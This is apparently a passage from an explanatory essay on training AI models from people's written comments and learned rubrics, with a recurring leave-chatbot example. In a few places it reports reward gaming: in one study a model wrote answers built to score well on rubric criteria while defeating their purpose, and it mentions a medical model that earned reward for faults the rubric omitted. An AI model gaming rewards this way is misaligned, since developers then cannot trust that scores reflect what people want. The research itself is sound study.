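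These are strong results for teaching a model to reach a goal that its reward already measures. Most of the tasks have a correct answer that software can check, and in Song and colleagues' experiments the model may have learned some information from a much larger one. The employee's complaint instead concerns what the chatbot's goal should be. Song and colleagues warn that real feedback may be noisy or subjective and will probably need filtering. A filter that removes odd comments could easily also remove unlisted reasons.

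### Comments from a simulated shopper

Recommending products is closer to the employee's case, because two people can want different things from the same list. In *More Than a Score*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which product an Amazon customer would review next. A low reward doesn't show whether such a model was wrong about the customer's taste or suggested something she already owns.

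For each suggestion, a second language model simulated the customer. It read summaries of the customer's recent reviews and of other people's reviews of the product, then wrote a rating and a comment. In one example, the recommender suggested *Twilight* to a reader of fantasy adventures. The simulated reader gave it two stars out of five and asked for "less romance and more adventure", and the recommender changed its suggestion to *The Lightning Thief*. Training used both the original and revised suggestions, and the trained recommender worked without the simulated customer.

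On phones and accessories, the product that the customer reviewed next was among the top ten suggestions of the model trained with comments 5.25% of the time. The figure was 4.77% for a model trained from the same starting point with rewards alone. Training with comments took 1.47 times as long.

The researchers also varied the comments. "I like it" and "I do not like it" were about as unhelpful as no comment. Comments written for a different, randomly chosen customer made the recommendations worse than having no comments. A detailed but mistaken reason can therefore do more harm than no reason, and so can a false tag.

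Simulated customers, not real ones, commented on these suggestions. Their ratings differed from real ones by an average of 0.58 stars for books and 0.83 for phones and accessories, so the simulation was reasonable but far from exact. It was also based on past reviews, so if a customer had just moved to a small flat and now wanted fewer bulky things, her simulated version would have had no reason to mention it. Chen and colleagues leave comments from real users to future work.

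### Why a reason can save so many attempts

Suppose a learner has to guess a four-digit code. If someone tells it only whether each guess is right, it may have to try all 10,000 codes. It needs at most 10 guesses if someone also tells it which positions are wrong. Each failed guess then rules out one digit at every position that is still wrong, so after nine failures only one digit is left for any position it hasn't solved. In general, for a string of L symbols from an alphabet of K, naming the wrong positions reduces the maximum number of guesses from K^L to K.

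Other kinds of feedback fall in between:

| Feedback after each guess | Most guesses needed | For a four-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | K^L | 10,000 |
| The first wrong position | L(K − 1) + 1 | 37 |
| Every wrong position | K | 10 |
| The first wrong position and its correct symbol | L + 1 | 5 |
| The whole string | 2 | 2 |

On the first guess, right-or-wrong feedback provides only about 0.0015 bits on average, because the reply is almost certain to be "wrong". Feedback on every position provides about 1.9 bits.

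*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory from examples like these. In the theory, a learner chooses an action, such as an answer to a question, and reads a comment on it. The action also earns a reward that the learner never sees. The learner tries to earn as much reward as possible using only the comments.

The *transfer eluder dimension* measures how hard it is to learn from comments which actions are good. Suppose a learner has tried several actions and read the comments. Another action is still worth trying if two possible goals fit the comments so far, but the action would be better under one goal than the other. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is worth trying in this sense. If it is small, a few comments are enough to learn which actions are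 good.

The exact definition uses a tolerance, ε (epsilon). Each comment has a *loss* between 0 and 1 that measures how badly it conflicts with a goal. Suppose the comments come from someone with one goal, and the learner is considering another:

- The second goal still fits if its expected loss over the earlier actions, beyond the lowest loss achievable for each one, adds up to at most ε².
- The goals disagree about a new action if the rewards they give it differ by more than ε.

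The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which some pair of goals meets both conditions at every step. The tolerance must be at least ε and stay the same throughout the sequence.

Xu and colleagues calculate the dimension for a mathematical argument with L steps and K options for each step. If the learner is told only whether the whole argument is correct, the dimension grows in proportion to K^L. Naming the first wrong step reduces this to K × L, correcting that step reduces it to L, and showing the whole solution reduces it to a constant. For a string of zeros and ones with feedback on every position, the dimension is 1, because knowing that a digit is wrong also reveals the right one.

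The paper also describes a learning method, HELiX, which keeps a set of possible goals and discards those that conflict too much with the comments. The total reward it misses over T attempts is at most roughly proportional to T^(3/4) times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension. Since T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, the average reward missed per attempt shrinks towards zero.

### What the learner has to understand

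The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The first is that the learner's hypothesis space includes the true goal, and that the learner knows which actions each goal would reward. The robot at the table would not meet this assumption because it could not represent the woman's distance.

The second assumption is that the learner can tell whether a comment fits a goal. This is easy in the code game because "the third digit is wrong" has one meaning, but "You got my leave wrong" could refer to the figure, the contract or the kind of leave.

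Finally, the comments must be unbiased, which means that on average the true goal fits them at least as well as any other goal. Occasional misunderstandings are acceptable if they don't consistently favour the same wrong goal. But a language model that always interprets "you got my leave wrong" as a complaint about arithmetic will become more confident in the wrong goal with every such comment, just as it would if the employee kept clicking "Inaccurate".

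Misinterpreting detailed feedback can do a lot of harm because such feedback rules out many possibilities at once. Suppose the third digit of the code is 7, the learner guesses it correctly, and someone mistakenly calls it wrong. The learner rules out 7, then tries the other nine digits and finds that none of them works. With no digits left, the learner can at least tell that something went wrong. Comments on a chatbot's answers are rarely precise enough to produce such a clear contradiction.

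HELiX tolerates more error than this because it averages over many comments before discarding a goal, but it never restores a discarded goal. If the interpretation has an average error of up to Δ, the guarantee allows an extra loss that grows with √Δ, so reducing the error to a quarter would only halve that loss.

Xu and colleagues tested a version of HELiX built on a language model in the games Battleship and Minesweeper, where it earned more reward than ordinary step-by-step prompting. They checked ten games of Battleship by hand and found that the true hypothesis was still among the candidates at about 96% of steps. This is encouraging, but feedback like "hit" and "miss" is hard to misunderstand.

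Another result in the theory is that comments are at least as good as rewards if they can distinguish any two goals that would reward an action differently. A comment like "Not quite what I wanted" fails this test, even if it is sincere, because it fits almost any goal.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Even a perfect interpreter would be misled if people were wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known example, people compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality and didn't mention its position.

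Someone who prefers one chatbot answer simply because she read it first may praise its clarity. A model trained on such explanations would learn to value a difference in quality that didn't exist.

Some people in the stocking study may not have invented their explanations. *Stranger than Fiction*, a philosophical paper on made-up explanations, describes three possibilities. One person may have chosen a pair because its position made it look brighter to her. Her explanation is accurate, although her belief about the stockings is false. Another may have had no idea why he chose his pair and supplied a plausible reason. A third may have thought she was being asked to justify her choice, and looked for a good point in the stockings without trying to recall what had influenced her. A feedback box labelled "Why did you choose this answer?" could collect all three kinds of reply, and they would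 look alike in the data.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that participants in their experiments may have been responding to what they thought the researchers expected.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) give a more optimistic answer, based on better measurements, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers also estimated how much each attribute had mattered from the choices themselves, and compared these estimates with the participants' reports.

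The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 for homes in one study, 0.86 for homes in another, and 0.57 for films. Excluding people who had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, lowered these averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they weren't just inferring their reasons from what they had picked. They were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, such as whether they had used a shortcut.

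This is good evidence that people can often say what mattered to them, but the researchers had shown every relevant attribute on the screen and listed them all again later, so nobody had to find words for a reason that wasn't listed. Participants had also just made 100 similar choices, while a chatbot user usually explains a single reaction. Accuracy varied a lot from person to person, and a developer reading one comment can't tell how accurately its writer understands her own reasons.

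*Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson themselves thought people were often wrong about the causes of their behaviour but knew their own "emotions, evaluations, and plans" better than observers did. The employee's comment mostly describes what she wants the chatbot to do. She can know that she would have preferred a question first without knowing why the answer annoyed her.

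A feedback box could therefore put the question "What should it have done instead?" before the request for a reason. Revision methods need the answer anyway. But the question won't help someone who hasn't yet worked out what she would have preferred, like the graders who found their criteria only after reading more outputs.

### Vague comments and the cost of better ones

"This isn't helpful" is sincere and easy to write, but a model can learn little from it. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) applies research on human teaching to language models. It concludes that useful feedback describes the goal, compares the learner's work with it and explains how to close the gap. "Too long" describes a gap but not the goal, since the person commenting might want three sentences or just one fewer. The paper also cites a 1996 review in which feedback made human learners perform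 worse in 38% of cases, so adding comments doesn't always help people either.

Scheurer and colleagues probably ran into this problem. In an earlier study, they wrote the critiques themselves and often stated what the revised summary should include. A model trained on 100 of those critiques outperformed the original model. When they hired annotators, the critiques were more varied, and a model trained on 100 of them did worse than the original. The researchers suspect that this was largely due to the difference in the critiques.

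The instructions also limited what annotators could report. Each critique covered only the most important fault, so if an annotator had objected to both a missing fact and a cold tone, the model would have learned about only one of them.

Detailed critiques can be expensive to collect. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on collecting data and running human evaluations, or $8 for each of the 5,000 posts used in training. A critique alone cost less, because the annotators also wrote their own summaries and compared existing ones. But $8 per post is still a lot for a developer who wants hundreds of thousands of examples.

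Writing a comment takes time, and in the 2023 survey of ChatGPT users, far fewer had written one than had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those who write comments are unlikely to be typical. They may be more patient, more annoyed or more comfortable writing in the product's language, and a model trained on their comments would learn their preferences more thoroughly than everyone else's. Speaking is quicker, as Tesla's voice notes show, but a driver still has to work out what to say while watching the road.

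A model can write detailed critiques with little human effort, as in Song and colleagues' work, but they are not always right. Zhang and colleagues judged only 60% of their model-written step-by-step critiques valid. The model being trained still used them to correct its answers to more than half of its hardest questions, probably because it could check each revised answer against the reward and keep the ones that worked. A guess about what a user had in mind can't be checked this way.

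As a compromise, a model could draft a critique and let the person correct it. If the employee gave a thumbs-down, the chatbot could ask, "Would you like me to check which contract you mean before answering?" She would only need to say yes. But a wrong suggestion might influence her answer, as a menu does, especially if it sounded sensible and she had no clear reason yet.

### When software turns a comment back into a label

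A person's reason can be lost in training even after it has been collected. In Song and colleagues' method, the critique helps the model write a revision, but a separate reward determines whether the revision was an improvement. Suppose the reward for the employee's chatbot depends only on whether the answer contains a correct leave figure. The chatbot's first answer would then get the full reward of 1. In most of the experiments, an exchange ended once an answer was good enough, so the employee would not get to comment.

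Suppose the developers let her comment anyway. The chatbot follows her advice and revises its answer to "Which contract do you mean?" The revision contains no figure, so its reward is 0. If the first attempts had an average reward of 0.75, the revision's advantage is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. Training then makes the chatbot less likely to ask, even though the log contains exactly what she wanted.

Feedback modeling would at least use her words, because the model has to predict them. But the reward still determines which answers training encourages. A model could learn to predict "You should have asked which contract I meant" and keep giving the answer that prompts it.

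The same thing can happen in the other studies. Chen and colleagues' recommender earns the main reward only for suggesting the exact product that the customer reviewed next. If the reader of fantasy adventures went on to review a different adventure, *The Lightning Thief* would count as a mistake, even though it matched the request in the comment. When Zhang and colleagues use step-by-step critiques, the final verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" sets the reward. Song and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier method, which reduced comments to scores for separate parts of an answer.

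If software converts a person's written comment into a score that can't express her reason, it forces the reason into an option that doesn't fit, even though she was free to write anything. This is harder to notice than a bad menu. A Tesla driver can see that her reason isn't on the screen and complain, but someone who writes a comment never sees the options the software later sorts it into. Developers who look at the log will find the full comment and may assume the model learned from it.

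Scheurer and colleagues' older method avoids part of the problem, because it chooses revisions by whether they follow the critique. A revision that asks "Which contract do you mean?" would pass that test with no change to the reward. But the model applied the test poorly, and people preferred the revision it chose to a randomly selected one only 56% of the time. A revision can also follow the critique but introduce a new mistake, so developers would still need to check the rest of the answer.

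Developers could find out what their reward leaves out by taking a sample of comments, writing an answer that follows each one, and checking whether it gets a higher reward than the original answer. In the employee's case, the reward would fall from 1 to 0. Where the reward falls or stays the same, the developers can decide whether the comment is unreasonable or the reward is incomplete. If the reward is incomplete, they could add a written criterion based on the comment. They can do this months later if they have kept the original comments, but a click on "Inaccurate" doesn't record that the employee wanted a question.

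## Learning the rubric from people's comments and choices

Developers can turn one comment like the employee's into a criterion by hand, but they need software to find what thousands of comments have in common. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method for doing this developed at the AI company Sakana AI. The method is an example of *rubric learning*, inferring written criteria from people's comments or choices instead of having designers write them first.

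### From comments in the margin to criteria

Reviewers first highlight passages in documents and comment on them. A language model then reads the comments and drafts a rubric. Each criterion describes when it applies, what to object to and how it differs from similar criteria, with examples of real comments. If enough employees had complained about the leave chatbot, one criterion might apply when someone has several contracts and doesn't name one. The objection would be that the chatbot should have asked which one they meant. The criterion would exclude cases where the figure itself is wrong, and would include the employee's comment as an example.

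The first draft of the rubric is a guess, so the method tests how well it predicts the reviewer's comments. For each highlighted passage, a model reads the document and the rubric, writes a prediction of the reviewer's comment, and lists the criteria it used. A judge model then compares the prediction with the real comment. It scores from 0 to 10 how well the prediction raises the same concern in the same detail without unrelated criticism, and explains the score.

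Next, a model revises the rubric. It receives each prediction and the real comment, along with the score, the explanation and the criteria used, so it can trace a poor prediction to the criterion that caused it. It can narrow a criterion that is too broad, clarify when one applies, or merge two that overlap. If a reviewer raised a concern that the rubric doesn't cover, the model can add a criterion for it.

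After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that best predicts comments on a second set of documents, then test it on a third.

### Small gains on real reviews

Yoshida and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks. They compared it with giving the model no rubric and with retrieval, which shows the model the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric.

| Task | Source of the comments | No rubric | Retrieval | Full method |
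|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | Human reviewer | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.42 |
| Learners' essays | Human reviewers | 7.98 | 8.39 | 8.71 |
| Medical chats | Existing rubrics | 6.62 | 7.08 | 7.31 |
| Biology | Existing rubric | 0.56 | 2.30 | 2.75 |
| Chemistry | Existing rubric | 1.76 | 3.12 | 3.73 |
| Cybersecurity | Existing rubric | 1.18 | 4.76 | 7.43 |
| Education | Existing rubric | 1.37 | 2.26 | 3.95 |
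| Health | Existing rubric | 1.82 | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| Materials | Existing rubric | 1.79 | 2.06 | 2.31 |
| Average | | 2.90 | 3.97 | 4.93 |

Most of the improvement came from the first draft of the rubric, which already averaged 4.66. The rounds of revision added 0.27.

The gains were small on the two sets of real reviews. The essays left little room for improvement, perhaps because the highlighted passages averaged only six characters, so many comments probably concerned a single word. For the research proposals, the gain of 0.42 was smaller than the standard deviation between runs without a rubric (0.57), and the test set contained only three proposals.

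For the other seven tasks, a language model wrote the comments from existing rubrics, so there was a definite list to find. The method gained about 2 to 6 points on five of these tasks, but less than 1 on medical chats and materials. A human reviewer may have no written list, and may raise a point only once.

One reviewer, for example, said that large datasets need computing power for training but not for deployment, and asked whether that was actually an advantage. The predicted comment praised the student for acknowledging the limits on computing power, and scored 3. Probably no reusable criterion would have led the model to the reviewer's question.

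In a test on three of the tasks with constructed comments, the method also improved predictions when DeepSeek v4 Pro or GPT-5.4 wrote the comments. But the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged every prediction, and the researchers haven't checked how well it agrees with people on this task. The predicting model was also given the passage the reviewer had highlighted, so the scores don't show whether a learned rubric would help a model detect that something deserves an objection.

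### A complaint filed under the wrong criterion

Yoshida and colleagues published two versions of the rubric for research proposals. The first had five criteria: missing citations, unscientific tone, research questions that are too broad, unexplained theories and vague methods. Its example of vague methods was a reviewer's comment that it was "quite unrealistic to find 50 healthcare and 50 education professionals" for a bachelor's thesis. The criterion partly fitted, because the reviewer had also asked "Why 50?", but it didn't mention feasibility. The revised criterion did, so it included a reason that the first version had mostly missed.

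Another comment stayed under the wrong criterion when the rubric was revised. A student writing about medical image datasets had brought up the rising cost of healthcare, and the reviewer objected, "Now you are leaving the scope of augmenting medical image datasets". Both versions of the rubric used this comment as an example of a missing citation, although the passage had a citation. A student who followed that criterion would look for more sources to support a passage that the reviewer considered off topic. Software forced the comment into a category that didn't fit, as happens when a written comment is converted into a reward that can't express it, but here anyone who reads the rubric can see the mistake.

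The revised rubric had nine criteria. The four new ones covered misplaced content, unclear wording, literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, and praise for things such as well-formulated limitations. All are sensible, but a supervisor could probably have written most of them without reading the comments.

### Recovering a known rubric

For the six specialist subjects in the table, Yoshida and colleagues could compare the learned rubric with the one behind the comments. A judge model scored the learned rubric out of 10 on how much of the original it covered and on how well it avoided inappropriate extras. Coverage rose from 8.07 for the first draft to 9.24 for the revised rubric, while the score for avoiding extras fell slightly, from 7.99 to 7.80. More than half the improvement in coverage came from health, where the score rose from 3.00 to 6.80.

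A score of 9.24 shows that the method can reconstruct a list of criteria from comments based on it, which is easier than working out what an expert has never written down. One Gemini model had turned the original criteria into comments, and another turned the comments back into criteria, so a language model had already put every reason into words.

The learned rubrics also helped a model revise documents. The model started from deliberately poor drafts and revised each one three times. Without a rubric, the revised drafts met an average of 3.41 more of the original criteria than the poor drafts did. The gain was 4.03 with the first learned rubric and 4.30 with the revised rubric. However, neither rubric helped in education.

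### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, October 2025) looks for missing rubric criteria by comparing answers a model gives during training. Suppose a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards only a mention of limewater turning milky. One answer usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, but comparing them would show what the rubric ignores.

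At each training step, the method pairs eight of the model's current answers to a prompt with eight from an earlier version of the model. Another language model, o3-mini, lists differences between the paired answers that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Its instructions forbid criteria based only on its own knowledge. A second pass merges duplicates, and about eight new criteria are added to the human-written ones. The answers are then scored with the enlarged rubric.

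Rezaei and colleagues justify this mathematically by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria. The error in a training update is then limited by

error ≤ S × total weight of the missing criteria

where S measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's answers are to changes in its parameters. Adding a criterion that people really care about therefore lowers the limit. The argument doesn't cover adding one that nobody wants, which would introduce an error of its own.

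The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday prompts and tested it on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares its answers with another model's. The figures are the percentages of comparisons it won:

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
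| With criteria added from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| With criteria added from pairs, using the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| With criteria added from pairs, using the previous training step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Adding criteria drawn from pairs of answers worked better than keeping the rubric fixed or examining answers one at a time. But after adjusting for length, the fixed rubric's gain on AlpacaEval disappears, and the further gain from new criteria falls from about 8 points to about 3. Much of the raw improvement may therefore reflect the judge's preference for longer answers.

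Other evidence suggests that the new criteria were useful. The model's score on human-written rubrics for prompts it hadn't trained on rose from 61.0 to 63.2. In a separate experiment with expert questions, accuracy on difficult science questions rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

The researchers sorted the added criteria by theme. The most common theme was clear reasoning that others could reproduce, followed by practicality (8.3%) and resistance to gaming the rubric (7.7%). Others were organisation, causal explanation, evidence and uncertainty. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, the human-written rubric already required the hazards of each step, and the added criteria included instructions for purifying the product and ways to monitor each reaction.

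A chemist might well want both, but no chemist had asked for them. People wrote the original rubrics, and a language model supplied everything after that. Like the features that Movva and colleagues extracted from comparisons, the new criteria can reflect only differences that appear in the answers. Even if a leave chatbot once happened to ask which contract someone meant, o3-mini would have to recognise the question as an improvement rather than a failure to answer.

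*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) writes a new rubric for every answer. Human raters found its rubrics more relevant than a fixed checklist (3.97 against 3.33 out of 5) and slightly better at covering each answer's important faults (4.24 against 4.03). But the model learned to write rubrics from GPT-5's examples, so it has no direct way to learn what a user objected to.

### Working backwards from choices

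Many more people choose between answers than write comments, so some methods try to infer criteria from choices alone. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, its "constitution". *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process by looking for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of people's choices as possible.

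A language model first reads individual pairs of answers, along with the person's choice, and suggests principles such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, either voting for an answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. The method ranks each principle by how many of its votes match the person's choices minus how many don't, and keeps the highest-ranked principles.

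To test whether the method could recover known preferences, the researchers created 30 pairs in which an invented person preferred cats to dogs, green to blue and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The resulting principles often closely matched these three preferences. In another test, they reversed people's real choices. After learning principles from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices in new pairs, compared with 27% when it picked the answer it considered best. The method can therefore find preferences that a language model doesn't share, at least when they are easy to name and affect many of the choices.

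The method can miss rare preferences because, by default, it discards any principle that is relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. If employees with two contracts appeared in 2% of a leave chatbot's comparisons, it would discard "ask which contract" even if that principle explained every one of those choices. The broader principle "ask a clarifying question" might be relevant often enough to keep, but every employee who preferred a direct answer would count against it.

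A principle that survives may still not be anyone's reason. Findeis and colleagues note that several different lists of principles may explain the same data equally well. Some of their lists included principles that favored verbose or redundant answers, which the raters probably didn't consciously prefer.

### What a list of principles leaves to the judge

A list of the right principles also needs a rule for combining them before it can determine a choice. Suppose the principles learned from the answers about replacing a kitchen tap are to prefer short answers, early safety warnings and complete instructions. Answer A is shorter, while answer B is more complete and starts with the warning. If the principles count equally, B wins two to one. But if the principle that best predicts people's choices takes priority, and that principle is brevity, A wins.

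Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared two ways of applying principles learned by Findeis and colleagues' method from three public datasets. One was a majority vote of the principles, and the other was a language model that read the whole list. The two made the same choice only 73% of the time. The language model matched people's choices in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.7% for the majority vote.

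The language model judge could weigh the principles more sensibly, but it could also apply criteria that aren't on the list, which would make a missing reason harder to notice. If the list omits safety warnings and the model picks B because of the flooding risk, the choice will wrongly appear to follow from the list.

Different models also interpret the same words differently. When two models agreed that a principle was relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time. A single model agreed with itself about 81% of the time when asked again. Clifford and colleagues had a model rewrite weak principles using examples of where they succeeded and failed. This nearly closed the accuracy gap between the judge (65.5%) and the majority vote (64.6%), but both failed to match about a third of people's choices. People probably made some of those choices carelessly, and may have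 made others for reasons that weren't on the list.

### Testing the criteria themselves

Accuracy alone is a weak test of learned criteria, because a judge can compensate for a poor list of them. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Amazon, adds three tests that are more direct.

*Applicability* is the average share of a rubric's criteria that are relevant to a prompt. *Specificity* is the rubric's applicability on the dataset it was learned from minus its applicability on a different dataset. A specificity of zero means the rubric applies equally well to both, so it hasn't captured anything distinctive about the people or prompts it was learned from.

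*Effective dimensionality* estimates how many different things the criteria measure. The researchers score many answers on every criterion and use the variation in the scores to calculate

effective dimensionality = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the variation that lies along the i-th independent direction. With two criteria and an even split, the result is 2. If 90% of the variation lies along one direction, perhaps because "clear" and "easy to follow" almost always get the same score, the result is about 1.4.

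The researchers tested their method for learning rubrics and five earlier ones on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of comparisons. AgentEval writes criteria from a task description, while the others start from choices.

| Method | Criteria | Applicability | Specificity (percentage points) | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse constitutional AI | 4 | 63% | −4.6 | 4 |
| AgentEval | 4 | 82% | −5.9 | 3 |
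| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 3% | +2 | 10 |
| AutoRule | 25 | 40% | +4.3 | 18 |
| CritiQ | 9 | 75% | +1 | 7 |
| PReMISE | 20 | 58% | +7.5 | 15 |

Inverse constitutional AI and AgentEval produced criteria so general that they applied more often to the other dataset than to the one they came from. Auto-Rubric's criteria were too narrow. It had 20, each applying to 3% of prompts on average, so the average prompt had fewer than one relevant criterion. CritiQ's criteria applied widely but were hardly specific to the dataset they came from. AutoRule came closest to PReMISE, but its criteria applied less often and scored poorly in a separate check of whether each was clear and measured only one thing.

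Auto-Rubric nevertheless predicted people's choices most accurately on average across four datasets, at 68.7%. The judge probably made many of its choices for reasons that weren't in the rubric. PReMISE's original rubrics did best on the three new tests combined, but had the lowest accuracy, at 65.0%.

Roy and colleagues then kept only criteria that favoured the chosen answer often enough. Accuracy rose to 68.6%, but on UltraFeedback applicability fell to 34% and effective dimensionality to 11. This filtering can remove a minority's real reason. When raters compared tap answers A and B, 40% chose B because of the warning. A criterion for early warnings would therefore favour the chosen answer only 40% of the time, and any threshold above 50% would exclude it.

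The criteria were also easy to exploit. Roy and colleagues had a language model write answers meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and 46.4% of these attempts succeeded. Rewriting the criteria to block such tricks reduced the figure to 36.0%. The researchers tested the rubrics only as instructions for judges, so it is unknown how a model trained on them would behave.

### Can these methods find a reason nobody listed?

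To recover an unlisted reason, a method has to notice it, describe it correctly and keep it. The complaint about scope in the research proposal was noticed but described incorrectly. Many rare reasons are probably described correctly but then dropped. On UltraFeedback, PReMISE merged 3,151 candidate criteria into 711, but only 40 of these came from at least ten candidates. The final rubric contained 20 of the 40. Most of the discarded criteria may have been trivial, but a count can't distinguish a trivial complaint from a rare and serious one.

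The best evidence that people contribute something beyond the task instructions comes from *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), which builds rubrics from people's exchanges with AI agents. Rubrics that a language model wrote from the instructions alone failed to identify poor work. On writing tasks, the rubrics built from exchanges caught about as many failures as rubrics written by senior doctoral students in computer science. On data visualisation, they caught 17.9% more than the human-written rubrics, but those were written by general workers, who the researchers suspect had less training and motivation.

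So interaction with people can reveal faults that a language model wouldn't list from the instructions. But this doesn't show that designers would have missed them, since the doctoral students did about as well by writing criteria directly. Similarly, the software's first draft of the criteria for research proposals omitted feasibility, but many supervisors would have thought of it. A language model can easily name most of the criteria in these studies once it sees an example.

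A harder test would be to plant an unusual reason in a small share of the comments and check whether it appears in the final rubric. The experiment with planted preferences, such as cats over dogs, was similar, but each preference decided a third of the pairs. Researchers could repeat it with a reason behind only 2% of the choices, or with one that takes a paragraph to explain.

Developers could also keep the comments that their rubric fails to predict. Feedback-to-Rubrics already scores every prediction, so people could look for unlisted reasons in the comments whose predictions scored lowest. These comments would partly serve the purpose of an "Other" option, and each would contain the person's own words. Predictions for the research proposals averaged 3.42, so someone might have to read most of those comments anyway.

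### A fixed list again

A learned rubric usually stays fixed once training starts, just like one that designers wrote. The model can then earn rewards for faults that the rubric omits, as the medical model did. Criteria drift also changes what people would say about the model's new answers. Rezaei and colleagues' method keeps adding criteria, but it doesn't ask people for them. Developers could instead pause training, collect comments on the latest answers and update the rubric, though none of these studies tested that with people.

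Suppose the leave chatbot's developers learn the criterion "ask which contract the employee means" from a year of comments, but don't specify that it applies only to employees with more than one contract. After training, the chatbot asks everyone. Employees with only one contract find the question irritating, but the old comments contain no complaints about it because the old chatbot never asked.
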